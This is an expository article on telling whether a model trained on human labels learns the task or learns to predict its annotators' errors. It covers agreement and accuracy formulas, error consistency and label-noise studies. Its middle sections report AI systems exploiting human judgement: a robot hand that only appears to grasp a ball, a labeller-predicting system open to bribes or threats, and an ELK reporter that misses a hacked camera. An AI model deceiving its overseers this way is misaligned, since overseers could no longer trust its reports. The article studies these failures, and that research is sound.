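# Inferring what a model has learned from its agreement with human annotators

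## Accuracy, agreement and shared errors

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples, such as posts, contracts or scans, that people called annotators have labelled with answers. The model adjusts until it can supply such answers itself. Annotators make mistakes, so some of their labels differ from the ground truth, which is the correct answer whether or not anyone has recorded it. Researchers can therefore score a model on the same test both by how often it gives the annotators' answer and by how often it gives the correct one. They compare the two scores to infer what the model has learned.

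Suppose developers train a classifier on human labels to sort factual claims into true and false. They test it on 1,000 new claims for which they have both the annotators' labels and the correct answers, which come from a slower, more careful check. The classifier matches the annotators on 850 claims (85%) and the correct answers on 750 (75%). The obvious interpretation is that it has learned to predict what annotators will say, including their mistakes. If the scores were reversed, most people would conclude that it had learned the task without learning the annotators' mistakes.

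The question matters less when developers have the correct answers, because they can retrain the model on them. It matters more where humans cannot check every answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for any human to judge reliably. One model might learn to tell whether such code is safe, and another whether a reviewer would call it safe. The two models give the same answers wherever reviewers are right. They differ on the code that reviewers misjudge, where nobody has a correct answer to score them against. Developers would therefore like to use tasks that people can check to diagnose which of the two a model has learned, before relying on it for tasks that people can't check.

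### Four rates and two kinds of error

The diagnosis runs on four quantities:

- a, the model accuracy: the share of items on which the model gives the correct answer.
- h, the annotator accuracy: the share of items on which the annotator gives the correct answer.
- g, the agreement rate: the share of items on which model and annotator give the same answer, right or wrong.
- s, the shared-error rate: of the items the annotator gets wrong, the share on which the model gives the same wrong answer.

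Anyone with the annotators' labels can measure g. Measuring the other three requires the ground truth, or at least a reference label, which is the recorded answer that a study treats as ground truth and which can be wrong. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, point out that many benchmarks confuse a with g. The builders of a benchmark typically collect several annotators' labels for each item, merge them by majority vote or averaging, and report a model's rate of agreement with the merged labels as its accuracy.

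The kind of errors annotators make matters as much as how often they make them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error from systematic error. Random error comes from things like ambiguous text or inconsistent judgement and pushes the labels in no particular direction. Systematic error departs from the intended concept in a consistent way, as when a labeller always misfiles a certain topic. For a model that learns from the labels, it is useful to treat an error as systematic if something in the item predicts it, and as random if nothing does.

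Random and systematic errors are not always easy to tell apart in practice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats the error in a label as the sum of three parts, one from the item, one from the annotator and one from the moment. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" can mislead a careful reader because its grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. An annotator without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, and does so again on a second pass. Another correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, then later rejects the same claim because of fatigue or distraction. The Venus error is random, so no model could learn to reproduce it. An ambiguous sentence produces systematic error if most annotators misread it in the same way. The vitamin D error could be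 either random or systematic. If one untrained annotator labels the whole training set, the labels on medical claims contain a predictable error that a model can learn. But if hundreds of people label a few items each and only some of them lack the knowledge, the same mistakes will look much more like noise.

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated how random and systematic coding errors affect a model's agreement with a coder and its accuracy. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, using five labels, and corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the remaining 1,000 items against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the coder's mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels. The mistakes had no pattern for it to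 learn, so it did not reproduce them and was marked wrong wherever the test labels were wrong. When the coder overused the rarest label heavily enough, the network learned the overuse along with the real pattern and scored higher against the coder's labels than against the true ones.

Human annotators' errors are rarely random. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) finds that models keep performing well under high levels of uniform noise but lose that robustness when the wrong labels come from people, because human errors correlate with the text and a model can learn the correlation. A test set labelled by the same annotators does not reveal this. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) points out that if one labelling process produced all the data, the whole dataset contains the same systematic errors, and a high test score may only show that the model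 has fitted them well.

### Counting the shared errors

In a task with two options there is only one way to be wrong, so a model and an annotator who both miss an item necessarily agree on it. Write b for the share of items that both get wrong. The model errs alone on a share (1 − a) − b of the items, and the annotator errs alone on (1 − h) − b. These are the only disagreements, which gives

g = 1 − (1 − a − b) − (1 − h − b) = a + h − 1 + 2b

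and therefore

b = (g + 1 − h − a)/2, with s = b/(1 − h).

The opening case left out the annotators' own accuracy. Suppose it is 80%. Then b = (0.85 + 1 − 0.80 − 0.75)/2 = 0.15, and s = 0.15/0.20 = 75%. The classifier repeats three quarters of the annotators' errors. Laid out over the 1,000 claims:

| | Annotators right | Annotators wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 700 | 50 | 750 |
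| Model wrong | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 850 agreements are the 700 claims that both got right plus the 150 that both got wrong. The classifier missed a quarter of all the claims. If its errors had been independent of the annotators' errors, it would also have missed a quarter of the 200 claims they missed, so both would have been wrong on 50 claims instead of 150.

Work on combining classifiers uses the same identity in reverse, to infer accuracy from agreement. Wu, Lawhern and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation*, estimated the accuracy of 13 classifiers without any correct answers. They assumed that the classifiers err independently, so that b is the product of two error rates, and solved for the accuracies from the 78 pairwise agreement rates. One model and one set of annotator labels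 give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to solve for the accuracies, and it would be strange to assume independence when the model was trained on those annotators' labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, warn that when independence fails, a second classifier used to check the first may make similar mistakes, and the first then looks more accurate than it is.

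Reviewing the disagreements does not reveal shared errors, because those occur where the model and the annotators agree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a review of 46 records on which language models and annotators disagreed. Most were model errors, but a substantial share were annotator errors, and crediting the models with those would have put their accuracy at 91% for GPT-4o and 87.5% for o3-mini. The study calls that conclusion premature, since nobody knew how often the annotators had also been wrong where the models agreed with them. For the classifier in the table, the same correction would make the estimate less accurate. Developers who re-examined only its 150 disagreements would find 50 claims on which it was right and raise its score from 85% to 90%, although its actual accuracy is 75%.

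### Agreement set against each accuracy

The comparison in the opening case sets agreement against model accuracy. From the identity above, g − a = h − 1 + 2b, and substituting b = s(1 − h) gives

g − a = (1 − h)(2s − 1).

So agreement exceeds model accuracy exactly when the model repeats more than half of the annotators' errors. When the annotators are right, the model agrees with them exactly when it is correct, so those items add equally to both scores. The difference comes from the items the annotators get wrong, on each of which the model either agrees with them or is correct. In the table, the model repeats 150 of the annotators' 200 errors and labels the other 50 items correctly, and this difference of 100 items produces the 10-point gap.

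The formula also caps the gap between agreement and accuracy at the annotators' error rate. If annotators are right 80% of the time, the gap can reach 20 points in either direction. If they are right 98% of the time, a model that copied all their mistakes would show a gap of only 2 points, which a modest test set could easily miss. The gap is zero when the model repeats half of the annotators' errors, but a model whose errors are independent of theirs repeats a share 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 75% of the time, that share is 25%. If the same model repeats 40%, it shares far more errors than chance would produce, but with annotators who are right 80% of the time, its agreement is still 4 points below its accuracy.

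Other researchers compare agreement with annotator accuracy instead. Here g − h = a − 1 + 2b, and by the same steps, g exceeds h exactly when the annotators share more than half of the model's errors. In the table, they share 150 of the model's 250 errors, or 60%, so agreement is 5 points above the annotators' 80% accuracy.

Burns and colleagues use both comparisons. In a procedure known as weak-to-strong training, they used a small model (the supervisor) in place of human annotators and trained larger models (the students) on its labels. After ordinary training, agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which they took to indicate that the student was imitating some of the supervisor's errors. They then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict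 the labels. In a handful of settings, this pushed agreement below the student's accuracy, and they read this as the student fitting the true concept better than it fit the labels. They had converted all 22 of their language benchmarks to tasks with two options. On such tasks, agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means that more than half of the student's mistakes were also the supervisor's, and agreement below the student's accuracy means that the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

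Both can be true of a single model. Suppose the annotators are right on 70% of items, the model is right on 80%, and both are wrong on 12%. Then g = 0.80 + 0.70 − 1 + 0.24 = 0.74. Agreement is above annotator accuracy because the annotators share more than half of the model's errors (120 of 200 per thousand items). It is below model accuracy because the model shares less than half of the annotators' errors (120 of 300). One researcher could publish this result as imitation and another as learning past the annotators, both with correct arithmetic. This conflict arises whenever g lies between a and h. In this example, that happens for any b between 0.10 (half the model's error rate) and 0.15 (half the annotators'). The two comparisons are guaranteed to lead to the same conclusion only when the model and annotators are equally accurate.

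### More than two options

With three or more options, model and annotator can both be wrong and still disagree. On an item that the annotator gets wrong, the model may now repeat the annotator's answer, give the correct one, or match neither. Write r for the share of the annotator's errors on which the model is correct. Items the annotator gets right still cancel out, so

g − a = (1 − h)(s − r).

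With two options, r is 1 − s and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With more than two, agreement can exceed accuracy even when s is below one half, as long as the model repeats the annotators' errors more often than it corrects them. Suppose annotators miss 200 items in 1,000, and the model repeats 60 of these errors, corrects 40 and gives a different wrong answer on the other 100. Agreement is then 2 percentage points above accuracy, though s is only 30%. Likewise, agreement exceeds annotator accuracy when, on the items the model misses, the annotators give the same wrong answer as the model more often than the right one.

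Xu and colleagues prove a result of this kind to certify models as better than humans. If, on the items annotators get wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one, then its agreement with the annotators is a lower bound on its accuracy. The wrong answer here must be the one the annotator gave. Suppose the correct answer is C on 100 items, and annotators said A on 50 of them and B on the other 50. A model that says C 40 times, A 30 times and B 30 times favours the correct answer over either alternative. But if it says A or B only where the annotators gave that same answer, it repeats 60 of their errors and corrects only 40, so agreement overstates its accuracy.

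The three headline rates also no longer determine b, which is now the share of items on which both give the same wrong answer. If they give different wrong answers on a further share d, the identity becomes g = a + h − 1 + 2b + d, which is one equation with two unknowns. On a task with many options, figures of 85%, 75% and 80% are compatible with any shared-error rate from 50% to 75%. Narrowing that range requires the item-by-item answers.

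Studies of pairs of models find that their wrong answers often coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated link, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. In a multiple-choice benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Polling them therefore helped little. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. If people are drawn to the same wrong options as models, d will be small and a task with several options will behave much like one with two. Evidence about agreement between models can't settle whether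 people are drawn to those options.

### Error consistency

The shared-error rate rises with the model's own error rate. On a two-option task, a model that is wrong most of the time will repeat most of the annotators' errors without having learned anything about annotators. Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced the measure in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image classifiers with human observers. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for how far two raters agree beyond chance, to whether each rater is right or wrong on each item, instead of to the labels themselves.

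The calculation starts from the observed overlap, the share of items that both judges get right or both get wrong. Two judges with accuracies a and h who err independently would produce an expected overlap of ah + (1 − a)(1 − h). Kappa is the excess over that figure as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap)/(1 − expected overlap).

A κ of 0 means that the judges' errors coincide as often as expected from their accuracies alone, 1 means that the judges are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and negative values mean that their errors coincide less often than expected. In the opening case the expected overlap is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65. With two options the observed overlap is the agreement rate, 0.85, so κ = 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. The model that fell between the two comparisons, with agreement of 74%, has an expected overlap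 of 0.62 and a κ of about 0.32. It therefore shares more errors with the annotators than chance would produce, whichever accuracy its agreement is compared with. With more than two options κ still counts only right and wrong, so two judges who give different wrong answers to an item raise it as much as two who give the same wrong answer.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains κ in terms of copying. When two judges are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed overlap. The paper also derives a correction for unequal accuracies, which gives a share of 62.5% in the opening case. A classifier that copied the annotators on 62.5% of the claims, and was right on two thirds of the others independently of them, would reproduce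 the table exactly. The copying is only an illustration, since, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two judges to be using the same strategy.

For comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found κ close to zero between people and standard image classifiers on two kinds of altered picture, line drawings and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Newer models can reach much higher values. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, κ between pairs of human observers averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The strongest frontier models reached 0.54 to 0.59 against the same observers. The opening classifier's 0.57 would fall within that range, slightly above the average human pair. However, detecting small differences in κ requires many test items. In simulations by Klein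 and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval around κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, which would make 0.57 and 0.489 hard to tell apart.

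## The case that a model learns to predict its annotators

Training on human labels rewards a model for giving the annotators' answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the opening case, annotators mislabel 200 of 1,000 claims. Suppose 150 of those 200 concern dietary supplements, a subject these annotators always get wrong, and the other 50 errors are random. A model that answers every claim correctly matches 800 of the labels, while one that gives the annotators' answers on supplements and correct answers on everything else matches 950. Training reduces a model's loss, a score that penalises departures from the labels, so it favours the model that reproduces the supplement errors.

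Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the most general form of this argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that "the best predictive explanation for human answers is one that predicts the systematic errors". That explanation predicts what people will say, which differs from the truth wherever people predictably go wrong. Yudkowsky attributes the problem to the environment rather than the learner. If he is right, a better learning algorithm does not help, because it comes closer to that explanation, errors included.

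The argument applies to an error only if most annotators make it. If 70% of annotators misjudge a certain kind of claim, a model matches more labels by giving the wrong answer, but if only 30% do, it matches more by giving the correct one. However, many models output probabilities, and in the second case these models get a lower loss by assigning 30% probability to the wrong answer than by assigning nearly all of it to the correct one. A model that does this has learned something about its annotators, but its agreement rate doesn't show it because that rate counts only the model's top answer.

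### Reasoning about the labeller

Paul Christiano's 2015 essay "Two Kinds of Generalization" draws a related distinction between two systems that label videos. One reasons about the human labeller to predict which label they would assign. The other reasons as the labeller does, connecting videos with descriptions in roughly the way a human brain does.

On ordinary videos the two systems would give much the same labels, but they differ on a video that contains no apple, only a written offer of $100 to the labeller for classifying it as one. If the labeller would take the money, the system that predicts labels answers "apple", while the system that reasons as the labeller does identifies only a piece of text. The difference becomes dangerous when someone searches for the input that a system most confidently classifies as an apple. If the system predicts labels, a powerful enough search will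 find bribes, threats and other ways of manipulating the labeller.

Christiano thought that a search for the simplest program would tend to find a system that reasons about the human, while a search for small circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple operations, would tend to find one that reasons as the human does. Training a neural network is not exactly either kind of search, so this distinction does not settle which system training produces.

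Shared errors would not always show that a system is predicting its annotators either. A system that reads sentences as people do will misread some of the same ambiguous sentences without modelling its annotators. The bribe is a cleaner test, because only a system that predicts the annotator would be expected to get it wrong.

### The diamond and the hacked camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more detailed version of the problem. In its example, an AI runs a vault that guards a diamond, because the vault has more sensors and machinery than a person could operate. The AI's predictor takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with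 the camera, and the video would look just as good.

To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on human answers about simple situations where people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly in situations where people can't.

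Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's own representation of the world and converts it into human terms. The predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while people think of a diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator checks where the diamond is and reports which description fits. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, since those are what a person would see, and reports what that person would conclude.

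| What happens | Human label for "Is the diamond in the room?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and a hacked camera hides the theft | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, both reporters match every label and have identical losses, agreement rates and accuracies. *ELK Proposal*, a later attempt to solve the problem, says the simulator succeeds because it "exactly reproduces the labeling process". The two reporters give different answers once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough to fool the people watching. If the training data include a case like the hacked camera, its label will be "yes", and training will penalise the translator for answering correctly.

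### Label errors and simplicity

Yudkowsky and the Alignment Research Center disagree about which part of this problem is hardest, with Yudkowsky putting more weight on errors in the labels. Christiano and colleagues at the Center accept that any systematic error gives the simulator an advantage, but they think developers have promising ways to remove or tolerate such errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, so that an honest reporter would rarely lose points. They could train an AI critic to point out how the human judges might be mistaken. They could also look for the few examples that do most to push the reporter towards simulation, and relabel or remove them.

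These methods would have to work very well. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, Christiano and colleagues think training can clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. In the supplements example, the annotators make 1,500 systematic errors per 10,000 labels. Ordinary annotation contains far too many errors for the two reporters to fit the labels equally well.

Christiano and colleagues worry more that training could find the simulator even with perfect labels, because the simulator might be simpler. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each large block. People explain these counts by imagining objects that move and collide in regular ways. The translator has to store the exact pattern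 of cells that makes up each object, whereas the simulator needs only the rules people expect objects to follow. As objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells but the rules grow more slowly, so past some size the simulator can be both simpler and faster to run.

*ELK Proposal* generalises the comparison by arguing that translation probably gets harder as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while simulating a human does not. Simulation may be easier still, because a predictor that has to anticipate what people do already contains a model of them, which the reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues consider this reuse almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together.

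The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for training methods that would produce the translator, and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. The translator distinguishes between an intact vault and a hacked camera showing the same video, while the simulator gives the same answer for both, so some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers were more sensitive to what was happening in the predictor. But a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible, which would make its answers vary without making them more honest.

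Other proposals were to identify the simulator by how much it helps another model predict human behaviour. The counterexample was a simulator so scrambled that nobody could adapt it for any other purpose. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled version would be simpler than the translator.

The counterexamples from Christiano and colleagues show that fitting the labels does not guarantee an honest reporter, but they leave to experiment how often training goes wrong. They discard a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work on far more capable systems. They also find it plausible, at first sight, that training on easy questions would produce the translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on and reporting it may be the most natural way to answer.

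### Reporters that reason on their own

According to a later argument, a reporter could fail even if it aimed to answer correctly. Giving it a better aim may therefore not be enough, although the name "human simulator" suggests that the problem is a model that aims to please people. People can answer the reporter's training questions, so it can get them all right by reasoning at roughly a human level, without consulting the predictor. It then fails on harder questions because it cannot work out the answers itself and has never learned to look up the information in the predictor. The human simulator is one member of this wider class of reporters.

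A reporter that reasons on its own need not reason exactly as people do, and it might avoid many of their mistakes. It could have a low shared-error rate and still miss a hacked camera that only the predictor can detect, so a developer should look for more than shared errors. Label errors still matter under this argument. The more human biases show in the training data, the more a model gains by predicting what people think instead of working out the answer.

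### What the rates should look like

If training pushes models towards predicting their annotators, the shared-error rate s should be high on systematic errors and rise with capability, because a more capable model can detect subtler patterns in what annotators get wrong. On random errors, s should fall towards zero as the model makes fewer mistakes of its own.

The rate over all errors can obscure this. We can compare three models on the earlier example of 1,000 claims with 150 systematic and 50 random errors. A weak model gets 40% of the claims wrong and a better one gets 10% wrong, both independently of the annotators. The third predicts the annotators' labels as well as the pattern in those labels allows.

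| Model | Accuracy (a) | Agreement (g) | Systematic errors repeated | Random errors repeated | Overall s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 56% | 60 of 150 | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Better | 90% | 74% | 15 of 150 | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| Predicts annotators | 85% | 95% | 150 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 75% |

From the weak model to the better one, s falls from 40% to 10%, so someone who tested only those two might conclude that more capable models stop reproducing their annotators' errors. From the better model to the one that predicts annotators, agreement rises by 21 points while accuracy falls by 5. This would be strong evidence that the model had learned to predict its annotators, since a model that was only improving at the task would not lose accuracy. A model could also skip the middle stage by learning the annotators' errors along with the task, in which case s on systematic errors would be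 high from early on.

The opening classifier also has an s of 75%. If the 150 errors it repeats are all systematic, it has learned everything it could about its annotators' mistakes and made 100 other mistakes of its own. If many of the 150 are random, something other than the training labels must explain the overlap. The headline rates are the same in both cases, so a test of the view has to separate the annotators' systematic errors from their random ones before counting how many of each the model repeats.

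### The robot hand

A robotics experiment that Amodei and colleagues described in 2017 is a standard example of a system exploiting human judgement. People judged how well a robot hand was grasping a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

Two writers later debated online what the robot hand example proves, partly in the voices of invented characters, one a pessimist about AI and the other an optimist. The writer who voiced the pessimist warned that they would not make all of the character's statements themselves. The pessimist cited the robot hand as evidence that models learn systematic human errors piece by piece, long before they have a full theory of the people rating them. The pessimist also said that people who train language models on human ratings report that larger models exploit raters' mistakes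 more, but called these reports anecdotal.

The optimist replied that the robot had learned by reinforcement learning from scratch, meaning by trial and error with no earlier training. The researchers had fitted a function to predict which behaviour people would prefer, then adjusted the robot's behaviour until it scored well on that function. The adjustments happened to find behaviour that looked good without being good, and the function did not distinguish between the two. Language models instead acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict a vast amount of human text. Developers then use human ratings to adjust them, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The optimist argued that such a model reasons with human knowledge and does not reason about its raters.

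This is a good objection to the robot hand example, because trial and error can find a blind spot in human judgement without the robot representing human judgement at all. The closest counterpart to a classifier trained on labels is the function that predicted people's preferences, and it did repeat their mistake. But it may have done so because it couldn't distinguish a real grasp from an apparent one either, rather than because it had learned how cameras mislead people. The experiment shows that a human error can pass through training into a system's behaviour, but it is far from showing that the system simulates humans.

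The pessimist answered that learning from human text makes the problem worse. A model that has read much of the internet already knows a great deal about what people fall for, and staying close to that model does not remove that knowledge. The optimist doubted that arguments about a perfect learner apply to real training, which does not search every possible program for the one that earns the most reward. The optimist also asked why GPT-4, which can describe bribing a labeller, doesn't try it. The pessimist replied that bribes and threats are poor ways for such a model to get high ratings, because labellers know it can neither pay them nor hurt them. Less obvious tricks would work better. Likewise, a classifier that had learned its annotators' weaknesses would show this by giving the same ordinary wrong answers they give.

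## The case that a model learns the task and discards annotators' errors

A model trained on flawed labels can end up more accurate than the people who supplied them. The argument is that correct labels all follow the same rule, so each one helps the model learn it, while random errors have no pattern to learn. A model could still memorise the wrong labels in its training data, but that would not help it predict labels on new items.

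### Training on mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested an extreme version of this idea in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added many randomly labelled copies to a set of correctly labelled images, trained networks on the result, and tested them against correct labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every correct one. Some random labels are right by chance, so at the highest noise level about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 if all had been random. A convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, still identified 91% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, a network reached 85% accuracy with 10 random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, a much harder collection, with five random labels for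 each correct one, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

Agreement would have been a very poor guide to what these networks had learned. The MNIST network would have scored only about 11% against new labels from the same noisy process.

Rolnick and colleagues suggest that a network can learn the task despite random labels because each small training step is averaged over a batch of examples. Within a batch, the random labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels push it the same way. The network needs more data when more of the labels are random. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images when each came with 10 random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with 50.

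In a second experiment, some wrong labels were more common than others, for instance the digit that networks most often confused with the correct one. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. But the chance of each wrong label depended only on the correct digit. A neatly written 4 was as likely to be labelled 9 as a badly written one, so the network could not predict from the images which 4s would be mislabelled.

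Chess gives a clearer case of a model outperforming the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in games between people rated no higher than a set limit. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the networks reached ratings of about 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the move most of them would choose is often better than the move any one of them makes. The networks surpassed the players only when set to choose the most probable move almost every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a model that samples moves in proportion to their probabilities can never beat the best player it learned from.

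A third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this kind of improvement over the experts requires their errors to be uncorrelated.

### When errors depend on the item

Later researchers tested networks on mistakes that people had made. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), paid online workers relabelled the training images of CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. Their mistakes depended on the individual image as well as its class. *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023) compared human and simulated mistakes in labelling overhead photographs. Human mistakes harmed the networks significantly more than uniformly random ones did, but they harmed two of the networks less than simulated mistakes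 that depended on the class.

The most informative experiment comes from *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, which found that models withstand uniform errors better than human ones. It used tweets in which 17 experts had marked each word's part of speech and crowd workers had later done the same. The experiment replaced up to 20% of the experts' labels with wrong ones, trained a language model on the result, and tested it against both the corrupted labels and the experts' originals. Errors that depended only on the correct label also did little harm. With the harder kinds of human error, the model's score against the experts' labels fell linearly as the errors increased, while its score against the corrupted labels appeared to rise. For that score to rise, the wrong labels must have been at least as easy for the model to predict as the correct ones they replaced.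 This counts against the general claim that errors are harder to learn than the task.

Errors that depend on the item are sometimes less harmful than this. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) reports that networks still performed well with 30% of labels wrong, even when the errors imitated failures to recognise an image, though they performed better when the errors were uniform. One reason may be that an error that depends on the item can still be a minority answer for that item.

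*Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) points out that one method of simulating item-dependent annotation errors copies the mistakes of neural networks, which may not resemble human ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) compared two generators of such errors with a record of how people's labels vary on CIFAR-10 images. One was consistently closer to the human labels, and its advantage grew as the error rate rose.

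### The argument from pretraining

Rolnick and colleagues' networks had to learn from the labelled images what each digit looks like. Developers now usually start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of text or images. Such a model may already represent whether a review is favourable or whether a claim is true. The labels then only have to identify which concept to use, and a few wrong labels are unlikely to change which one the model learns to use. Burns and colleagues give this as a reason to expect weak-to-strong training to work.

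A model may need few labels to identify a concept it already represents. As a rough calculation, suppose it represents 1,024 concepts that the labels might refer to. Picking one out takes 10 bits of information. If annotators on a two-option task make random errors 20% of the time, each label carries at most 0.28 bits about the correct answer, so 36 labels could be enough in the ideal case. To reproduce the annotators' quirks, the model would also have to learn which items they misjudge and how they label them.

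Pretrained models show some of this resistance. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) took image features that a network had learned without labels and trained only a linear classifier on them, using the error-prone human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They did not correct or allow for the errors, yet achieved the best results at the time on that benchmark. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* found that developers can locate wrong labels by finding held-out items on which a pretrained model has a high loss. The model's predictions are often more accurate than the labels. Random errors stood out clearly, but the method worked less well for human errors because the losses on them overlapped with those on correct labels.

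One problem with the argument is that a model trained on human text also represents people's misconceptions, so a pointer to "what most people would say" might need no more information than a pointer to "what is true".

The other problem is that describing a quirk takes a fixed number of bits, while the number of bits saved by learning it grows with the number of labels. In the example of annotators who always misjudge claims about dietary supplements, those claims make up 15% of the total. Suppose describing this exception takes 20 bits. A model that assigns every label an 80% chance of being right needs 2.3 bits to encode each supplement label, while a model that has learned the exception needs almost none. Learning the exception therefore saves bits overall after nine supplement claims, or about 60 claims in total. Neural networks don't literally count bits, but the calculation suggests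 that pretraining best protects a model from learning its annotators' errors when it learns from few labels or when the errors are rare or complicated.

### Zack Davis's version

Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* uses the label-noise results to question the argument from systematic errors. Its speakers are the optimist and the pessimist who also argued about the robot hand. The optimist, Simplicia, finds it plausible in theory that errors in human ratings would favour a model that games its training. But she can't reconcile this with networks that perform well on MNIST after training on 20 noisy labels for every correct one. She argues that if the result carries over to advanced AI, biased ratings should make a system slightly worse, not catastrophic, though she admits that it might not carry over.

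Simplicia also argues that training can find the intended solution even when a vast number of others fit the data. Her main example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face: networks trained on some of the sums learn a method that also works on the rest. She adds that two programs that represent words as lists of numbers, trained on different text, end up with very similar relationships between words. This supports the idea that pretraining finds concepts that are really in the data. The pessimist replies that modular arithmetic has a single consistent solution and that messier tasks do not. Also, because the training sums contain no mistakes, the arithmetic example does not show that networks ignore a predictable pattern of wrong answers.

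One critic objected that the MNIST experiment supports Yudkowsky's argument if it supports either side. The networks did well only when the correct label was the most common one, and Yudkowsky worries about cases where people predictably choose a wrong answer. A defender of the optimist replied that turning 1s into 7s a fifth of the time is also a simple, predictable error, yet errors like this barely affected accuracy. The critic answered that a network could learn this error, assign a 20% probability to 7, and still give 1 as its top answer.

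### What the best predictor of annotators would say

The critic's point holds for any task with two options. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator answers an item correctly. A model matches the annotator with probability p if it answers correctly and 1 − p if it answers incorrectly. The model that best predicts annotators' answers therefore answers correctly whenever p is above one half.

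Suppose annotators flip 20% of their labels at random, so p is 0.8 on every item. A model that has learned the task perfectly is 100% accurate and agrees with the annotators 80% of the time. A model that perfectly predicts the most likely human label gives the same answers, so it gets the same scores. Agreement is 20 points below accuracy for both models, so this gap does not rule out that a model is modelling humans. When there are more than two options, the correct answer only needs to be more common than each wrong one, which is why networks could learn MNIST from labels that were 89% wrong.

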